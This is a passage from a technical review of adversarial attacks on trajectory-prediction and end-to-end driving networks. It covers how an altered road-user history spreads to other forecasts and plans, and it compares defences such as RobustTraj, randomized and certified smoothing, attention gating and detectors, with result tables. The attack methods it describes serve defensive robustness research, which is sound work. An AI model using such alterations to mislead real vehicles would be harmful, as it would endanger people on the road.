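|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 85% | 49% | 51% | 38% |
| Trajectron++ | 70% | 49% | 109% | 37% |

The attack did twice as much relative damage to Trajectron++ as to AgentFormer when measured by ordinary FDE, but almost the same to both when measured by planning-aware FDE. The difference between the two models may therefore matter little for driving. These figures cover all agents together, so they don't show whether the errors that mattered were in the attacked car's predictions or had spread to those of other agents.

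The measure can also underrate errors that hide a danger, because it calculates sensitivity at the predicted position. In the intersection example, the model wrongly predicts that car C will stop before the ego vehicle's path. A small change in that forecast hardly affects the plan, so the sensitivity is low and the error gets little weight, even though it could cause a crash. With the weights from the head-on example, a forecast that hides a danger always gets the minimum weight of 1, while a false alarm gets more.

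A simple fix would be to calculate the sensitivity at both the predicted and the true position and use the larger value. Without such a change, planning-aware errors reveal attacks that cause needless braking better than they reveal attacks that hide a crossing car.

### Networks that predict and plan together

Some newer systems output a path for the ego vehicle together with forecasts for the other agents, without a separate planner. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first starts from the output of a separate perception system, while the second, known as end-to-end, turns sensor data into a driving path in one network. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end network, still has recognisable modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, but they are all trained together.

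When a combined network predicts the ego vehicle along with the other agents and uses the ego vehicle's forecast as its plan, an attack can spread to that plan as it would to any other agent's forecast. With a separate planner, a wrong forecast for the ego vehicle need not affect how the car drives. In the tests with deleted road users, removing agents that had not influenced the driver still changed the forecast for the ego vehicle, especially in the joint model. A combined network with the same weakness would change its plan because of road users that don't matter.

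The plan can also change even if every forecast for other agents stays correct, because the network may pass information about the attacked car directly to the part that chooses the path. A conventional planner offers some protection because it checks the path against the forecasts and can reject a path that leads to a collision. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that end-to-end planners lack an explicit estimate of collision risk and proposes a separate monitor to estimate it.

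*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed results on how other road users can mislead these networks. The researchers pick a random vehicle from a nuScenes scene and make it drive aggressively, for example by cutting in or tailgating. Software generates possible paths, simulates how the vehicle would follow them, and repeatedly refines those that come closest to the ego vehicle without hitting it. Another network then generates matching camera images.

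The evaluation includes only scenes in which the ego vehicle could follow its recorded path without a collision. The table gives the share of planned paths that collide, averaged over the first one, two and three seconds. The re-rendered scenes have artificial images but the original traffic.

| Network | Original scenes | Re-rendered scenes | Aggressive vehicle | Increase over re-rendered scenes |
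|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 times |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 times |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% | 7 times |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% | 10 times |

The re-rendered scenes raised the collision rates only slightly, so most of the increase comes from the aggressive driving, not the artificial images. The search for aggressive paths used none of the four networks, which suggests that they share a weakness. *FocalAD* (2025) reports a collision rate of 0.97% for its own combined network on the same scenes, up from 0.09% on ordinary nuScenes data. It describes this 10.8-fold increase as the smallest of any network it compared, although Xu and colleagues' figures for SparseDrive give a 9.6-fold increase.

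*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD in a simulation where the networks' decisions affected what happened next. It used more than 500 segments of Waymo data with cut-ins, sudden braking and conflicts at intersections. Both networks drove markedly worse when nearby vehicles behaved this way.

These tests measure how well a network handles a vehicle that is driving dangerously. A small alteration to a car's history is a different problem, because the car may look normal to a human driver. The collision rates also don't show whether the network mispredicted the aggressive vehicle or another road user, or predicted everyone correctly and still chose a bad path.

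In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing the prediction stage. Altering the camera images raised the average error of UniAD's planned path from 1.08 m to as much as 2.55 m, and VAD's from 0.73 m to 1.35 m. They also trained UniAD with disturbances at five points: the images and four links between modules. Disturbing the link from tracking to forecasting improved robustness more than disturbing any other single point, and omitting this link from the five did the most harm.

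They conclude that the link is both important and fragile. This is relevant because the link carries the network's information about each road user's past, which an altered history would change. However, the evidence is indirect because it shows which disturbances are useful in training, and those disturbances can affect all road users at once.

An attacker may be able to change the ego vehicle's path without going through the forecasts. In *Off the Rails* (2026), barely visible changes to the camera images caused errors in the part of DiffusionDrive that scores possible paths for the ego vehicle. In some scenes with a vehicle ahead, the network then picked a fast path straight into it. A test of spread in combined networks should therefore alter only one road user's history and record the planned path as well as the forecasts, but none of these experiments does both.

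### What developers put on the road

Most of the evidence on per-agent and joint prediction comes from research models, which may differ from those in use. In 2021, Ivanovic and Pavone, who both worked at NVIDIA, described the typical industry system. A learned model forecasts the trajectories of the agents around the car, and a separate planner uses the forecasts to find a smooth path without collisions. They cited safety reports from eight developers, including Waymo, General Motors, Zoox and NVIDIA. They added that real planners used search and optimisation methods much more often than neural networks.

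Their description fits both per-agent and joint forecasts, and it predates most of the combined networks above. Wang and colleagues found that most research approaches still used per-agent prediction in 2025 because it is simpler, and that many benchmarks encouraged this by scoring one agent at a time. They want benchmarks to reward joint prediction more, but warn that it can take much more computing time.

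At least one company in the car industry is studying the choice between per-agent and joint prediction. Konstantinidis and colleagues compared the two, and three of them worked in early-stage development of automated driving at CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company. The group favours joint forecasts as input for a planner, but its experiments did not include a planner.

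## Which defences limit the spread?

Most tests of defences report the error for the attacked agent or an average over all agents, so they don't show how much a defence reduces the spread of an attack. Certified smoothing provides the clearest limit. It can guarantee that one pedestrian's forecast will move no more than a certain distance when anyone's history changes, but so far only if the change is small.

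| Defence | Effect on the four routes to other agents | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Should weaken all four | AgentFormer (joint), Social-GAN |
| Smoothing one agent's history | None | Trajectron++ and ADAPT, forecasting one agent |
| Certified smoothing of all histories | Limits all four, for small alterations | Pedestrian models of both designs, one forecast at a time |
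| Dropping agents in training | Weakens the interaction encoder | MultiPath++ (per-agent) |
| Attention gating | Partly closes the interaction encoder | CRiTIC, with six trajectories per agent |
| Detecting altered histories | Blocks all four if the detector is right | AgentFormer, Social-GAN |

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the network learns from altered histories. At each step, an attack searches for the alteration δ that increases the loss L the most, and training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on that example:

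min_θ max_δ L(X + δ, Y)

Cao and colleagues, who developed the RobustTraj defence, found that plain adversarial training works poorly on predictors that draw random hidden codes. When the attack could shift positions by up to 1 m, this training lowered AgentFormer's ADE under attack from 8.57 m to 6.81 m but raised its ADE on normal traffic from 1.86 m to 2.56 m.

The random codes make the attack's gradient noisy, so the network trains on weak attacks. To avoid this, RobustTraj replaces the codes with their average values when searching for an attack. Cao and colleagues call this a deterministic attack.

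Training can also become unstable. The alteration is capped at 1 m, but nothing limits how much the encoder magnifies it. The alterations also change as the network learns, so the encoded histories become an unreliable signal. The network may then learn to generate futures from the hidden codes alone.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated this failure with images of handwritten digits. A network had to complete a digit from its top-left quarter. After adversarial training, it drew the same digit for different quarters whenever the hidden code was the same. A trajectory predictor that failed in this way would be useless, even though it would resist every attack, because no road user's history would affect its forecasts.

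RobustTraj therefore trains the network on a sum of three terms:

L(X + δ, Y) + L(X, Y) + β d(f(X + δ), f(X))

The middle term keeps normal traffic in the training. In the last term, f is the encoder and d measures how far the alteration moves the encoded histories. The weight β is 0.1. RobustTraj also adds training scenes in which a vehicle model moves agents forwards, backwards, left or right of their recorded paths without causing collisions.

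The table shows how each part affected the smaller AgentFormer, with alterations of up to 1 m.

| Training | ADE on normal traffic | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.05 m | 11.53 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.78 m | 9.20 m |
| With the deterministic attack | 2.55 m | 4.35 m |
| Plus the limit on encoded changes | 2.31 m | 4.28 m |
| Plus normal traffic | 2.19 m | 3.83 m |
| Plus extra scenes | 2.11 m | 3.82 m |

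In RobustTraj, training against the deterministic attack provided most of the robustness, and the other parts mainly restored accuracy on normal traffic. For the full AgentFormer, RobustTraj lowered the ADE under attack from 8.57 m to 2.86 m and raised the ADE on normal traffic by 5%, to 1.95 m. For Social-GAN, it lowered the ADE under attack from 20.15 m to 6.94 m and raised the ADE on normal traffic from 4.80 m to 5.07 m.

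Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner. The normally trained version led to ten collisions under attack, and the RobustTraj version avoided all of them. This is encouraging, but ten cases is a small sample, and the other cars replayed their recorded paths.

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues trained with drivable alterations instead and report a 54% increase in robustness.

RobustTraj should also reduce spread, because it limits changes to the encoded information that the decoder uses for all agents, and its loss includes every agent's forecast. However, the published errors combine all agents, so most of the gain could come from a better forecast for the attacked car alone.

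Reducing the spread is also not always an improvement. Training compares the forecasts with the recorded future, which is the right target only if the attack falsifies the observed track. The same training could therefore protect against a lidar attack but make the model underestimate how other road users react to a car that really drives differently.

### Averaging over noisy histories

Randomized smoothing runs the predictor several times with different random noise εᵢ added to the history, then averages the forecasts:

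g(X) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(X + εᵢ)

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a model's input, which can disrupt the precise alteration an attack usually depends on. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tested this defence against the drivable attack by Schumann and colleagues. Each forecast used 20 runs, with noise added to either the positions or the control inputs.

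Position noise and acceleration noise produce very different paths. With positions every 0.1 seconds, independent position noise of 0.25 m implies typical accelerations of about 60 m/s². Acceleration noise of only about 1 m/s² is enough to move the end of a twelve-step path by about 0.25 m.

The table gives the ADE with noise equivalent to 0.25 m. The attack could move the car by at most 0.25 m or 1 m.

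| Model and dataset | Noise | Normal traffic | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 m | 4.989 m | 6.335 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 0.341 m | 1.405 m | 2.708 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control inputs | 0.533 m | 2.822 m | 4.880 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control inputs, also in training | 0.376 m | 0.487 m | 1.104 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 m | 0.655 m | 0.747 m |
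| ADAPT, rounD | Positions | 1.504 m | 1.582 m | 1.644 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | Control inputs | 0.494 m | 0.541 m | 0.569 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 m | 0.663 m | 2.057 m |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 0.471 m | 0.637 m | 2.020 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 m | 1.867 m | 2.952 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Control inputs | 1.164 m | 1.509 m | 1.428 m |

The best result was for Trajectron++ on the roundabout dataset, rounD, where control noise in both training and forecasting cut the model's error under the weakest attack by 90%. It also more than tripled the error on normal traffic, so the paper's conclusion that smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, doesn't hold in this case, an exception noted in the paper's discussion of the results. On L-GAP, position noise reduced the same model's error under that attack by only 4%.

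ADAPT did best with control noise, which slightly improved its normal forecasts on both datasets. Position noise made its forecasts on rounD much worse, with or without an attack. The wrong noise setting can also do more harm than the attack. With control noise equivalent to 1 m and no noise in training, Trajectron++ had an error of 10.604 m under the weakest attack on rounD, twice the error without a defence. A developer would have to choose the noise separately for each model.

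Averaging can also lower the ADE without making any single forecast better. If half the runs put a car 2 m left of its true path and half put it 2 m right, every run has an ADE of 2 m, but the averaged forecast has an ADE of zero. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the attacker searched for alterations that mislead the smoothed model or only the original one. If the search targeted only the original, an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do more damage.

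This form of smoothing doesn't block any of the routes through which an attack can reach other agents, because it adds noise only to the history of the agent it forecasts. In the experiments, that agent is also the attacker. To forecast a pedestrian near the attacker's car, the method would add noise to the pedestrian's history but leave the car's altered history unchanged.

### What smoothing a joint model would require

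A joint model would need noise on every history, since any road user could be the attacker. One set of 20 runs could then smooth the forecasts for all agents. But independent noise also blurs the relations between agents. If each car's position varies by 0.25 m in a given direction, the distance between two cars in that direction varies by about 0.35 m.

The larger difficulty is combining the forecasts. Suppose cars A and B approach the narrow gap, and whichever goes first moves 20 m while the other waits. If A goes first in 11 of 20 noisy runs and B goes first in the other 9, averaging the positions moves A by 11 m and B by 9 m. The averaged forecast then has both cars entering the gap, which happens in none of the runs.

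Averaging modes with the same number from different runs can cause a similar error, because mode 1 may mean "A first" in one run and "B first" in the next. The software would have to match whole scenes before combining them.

A defence that combines repeated predictions could also select the scene with the most votes, which would keep the forecast consistent. But if the vote were 11 to 9, an attack that changed two votes would reverse the result. Keeping both scenes and weighting them by their share of the runs, 0.55 and 0.45, would also keep each scene consistent, and changing two votes would shift each weight by only 0.1. This might work well for two cars, but scenes with many agents could produce too many different combinations to group reliably.

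### Guarantees for small alterations

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied randomized smoothing to pedestrian trajectory prediction in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*. They take the median, for each coordinate, of the forecasts made from noisy inputs, because a few extreme forecasts can distort the mean. They can then calculate how far an alteration to the input could move the median.

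Let R be the total size of the alteration, meaning the square root of the sum of all squared shifts, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed coordinate must stay between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts made from the original history:

q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ smoothed forecast ≤ q(Φ(R/σ))

Here q(p) is the value below which a share p of the forecasts fall, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If R is half of σ, the median must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles. More noise gives narrower limits but less accurate forecasts.

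In the experiments, R was 0.1 m over nine observed positions, so an attacker who shifted all nine equally could move each by only 3.3 cm. Many of the attacks on cars allow shifts of up to 1 m.

For AutoBot, a joint model, smoothing raised the FDE from 1.14 m to 1.17 m, and the guaranteed worst FDE was 2.05 m. In 53% of cases, at least one neighbour was within the guaranteed range around the predicted pedestrian, whereas the ordinary predicted collision rate was 9.3%. A planner that avoided every position in that range might therefore brake far too often.

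Bahari and colleagues also used a model called EqMotion to compare noise on one pedestrian's history with noise on everyone's. At the same FDE of 1.13 m, the guaranteed range around the final position grew from 0.99 m to 1.21 m. They attribute the increase to the connections between agents. The 1.21 m range also covers an attack that changes only a neighbour's history, so it limits how far such an attack can spread. This limit is probably loose, because the range must also cover changes to the pedestrian's own history.

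Even with 100 noisy runs, EqMotion took less than 0.1 seconds per forecast on one graphics card. A filter that removed some of the noise before prediction narrowed the guaranteed range from 1.20 m to 0.78 m at an FDE of 1.2 m.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, give a different guarantee, which is that the forecast error will stay below a chosen threshold. They add noise to the histories of the predicted pedestrian and all neighbours, then count how often the error is acceptable. If this happens with probability p, the smoothed model passes the same test for every alteration up to the size

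R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ is 0.3 m and p is 0.99, R is about 0.70 m. In practice, the method uses a cautious lower estimate of p. TrajRS can require either that the best of 20 forecasts is accurate enough or that nearly all forecasts are. Bahari and colleagues' guarantee covers only the best forecast when a model produces several.

Under the stricter requirement that all forecasts be accurate, TrajRS certified an R of 0.73 m for Trajectron++ and 0.25 m for AgentFormer with a threshold of 3 m. With a threshold of 2 m, it could certify only Trajectron++. These results cover one pedestrian in one scene, so they don't show that per-agent models are more robust. The requirement also penalises varied forecasts, which AgentFormer aims to produce.

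If R is 0.73 m, a single attacker can shift each of eight observed positions by about 26 cm. The total limit stays the same if several people's histories change, so each history can change less.

Smoothing hardly affected the accuracy of Trajectron++ on normal data, where its best-of-20 average displacement error (ADE) fell from 0.29 m to between 0.26 m and 0.28 m. Strong noise raised MemoNet's error from 0.21 m to 0.59 m. The comparison may favour smoothing, because the smoothed versions select 20 representative forecasts from 200,000, while the originals produce only 20.

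A car could not calculate the TrajRS guarantee while driving, because the calculation requires the pedestrian's true future. Developers can use it only to test a model on recorded scenes. Both studies also certify one agent's forecast at a time, which doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are consistent with each other. If two pedestrians should pass 1.5 m apart and each forecast may be wrong by 1 m, both forecasts can stay within their limits and still show the pedestrians colliding.

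### Limiting who can influence whom

If the model forecasts each agent using only the road users that matter to it, an attacker has fewer ways to affect the rest of the scene. The simplest method is to delete some agents during training, so that the network learns to forecast without them. Roelofs and colleagues tested this with MultiPath++, a per-agent model, by deleting context agents (those whose futures the model does not have to forecast) with a probability of 0.1. The last column gives the average absolute change in the ego vehicle's minADE when all non-causal agents are removed.

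| Agents dropped in training | minADE | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 m | 0.226 m |
| Any context agents | 0.948 m | 0.209 m |
| Stationary context agents | 0.819 m | 0.183 m |

Dropping stationary agents made the model more accurate and reduced its unwanted sensitivity by 19%. Roelofs and colleagues think this worked better than dropping context agents of any kind because stationary agents are less likely to matter.

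A separate experiment used human labels to drop only non-causal agents. The change fell from 0.150 m to 0.138 m, and minADE improved from 0.395 m to 0.373 m. These gains are useful, but the encoder still connects agents, and the tests did not include altered histories.

Attention gating can block individual connections between agents. The CRiTIC model in *Curb Your Attention* encodes each agent separately, then uses a second network to estimate, for every pair, whether one agent influences the other. A penalty keeps the number of connections low, and the prediction network suppresses attention between unconnected agents. The paper reports up to 54% better robustness to the removal of non-causal agents, without a significant loss of accuracy.

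An attacker might still be able to open a closed gate, because the network that sets the gates uses the same histories. The network also passes information between all agents before setting them, so altering A's history could change whether B influences C, even if A has no open connection to either. Researchers could test this by attacking the gates directly.

The gates also rely on Granger causality, under which A influences B if A's past helps to forecast B beyond what B's own past shows. This tests predictive usefulness, so when two cars brake for the same traffic light, one could count as influencing the other unless the model already knows the state of the light. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists another causal defence, which tries to estimate direct effects, but reports that research still concentrates on white-box attacks.

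In a joint model, gates in the encoder would leave the later routes open, including the scene scores. One solution is to divide the scene into groups and score each group separately. JFP's formula does this automatically when its graph has no connection between two groups. If the energy is E₁ for one group and E₂ for the other, the probability of the whole scene is proportional to

exp(−E₁ − E₂) = exp(−E₁) × exp(−E₂)

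Changing the first group's energy then does not affect the second group's probabilities. But the per-agent network that supplies JFP's trajectories would need the same separation, and the attacker must not be able to change the groups.

All these methods risk ignoring an agent that matters. If a filter has an independent 2% chance of wrongly ignoring each of five agents that matter, the chance that it ignores at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. People also disagree about which agents matter, as the Waymo labels show, so a filter trained on labels would have to err on the side of keeping agents.

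A planner should therefore still check for collisions with every road user, including those whose influence the predictor suppresses. These checks don't remove all of the risk. At the intersection, the pedestrian may never enter the ego vehicle's path, but if the model leaves them out, it may wrongly forecast that the oncoming car will turn. CRiTIC lets users adjust the connection threshold after training. Lowering it keeps more agents but also gives an attacker more connections to use.

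### Detecting altered histories

A detector could stop an attack before it reaches the encoder, which would block all four routes in either kind of model. The simplest check looks for impossible accelerations, but it would miss attacks that change control inputs within normal limits. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* uses such an attack partly because simple filters cannot easily detect it. The paper also mentions a detection method by Fan and colleagues (2024).

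Cao and colleagues compared RobustTraj with an earlier defence that detects suspicious histories and smooths them. This defence smooths the observed path itself rather than averaging several forecasts. The table shows the results for AgentFormer with alterations of up to 1 m.

| Defence | ADE on normal traffic | ADE under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.86 m | 8.57 m |
| Smooth every history | 2.41 m | 7.44 m |
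| Smooth only suspicious histories | 2.03 m | 7.59 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.95 m | 2.86 m |

The detector avoided most of the accuracy loss caused by smoothing every history, but the attack remained almost as damaging. Smoothing was the weaker part of this defence, since even applying it to every history lowered the error under attack by only 13%.

False alarms would be a problem in traffic. If a car checks 20 road users ten times per second and the detector is wrong in 0.1% of checks, it raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. The software also needs a safe response to an alarm. If it deletes the suspicious car from the scene, it may ignore a real vehicle. It could instead keep the car as an obstacle but stop using its history to forecast other road users.

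Comparing a per-agent model with a joint one might provide another check. Exact models would give B the same probabilities, so a large disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. In the earlier example of an attack on two cars at a gap, the joint model and the per-agent model with a weak link differed by 0.08 on B's probability of going. A warning threshold of 0.05 would detect this attack but would be useless if the models often disagreed by 0.1 in normal traffic.

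None of the defence experiments described here tests such a check. Attacks transfer between AgentFormer and Trajectron++, so both models could make the same mistake. The check would also miss an attack that changes only the combination of futures, as in the earlier example of two pedestrians at a crosswalk.
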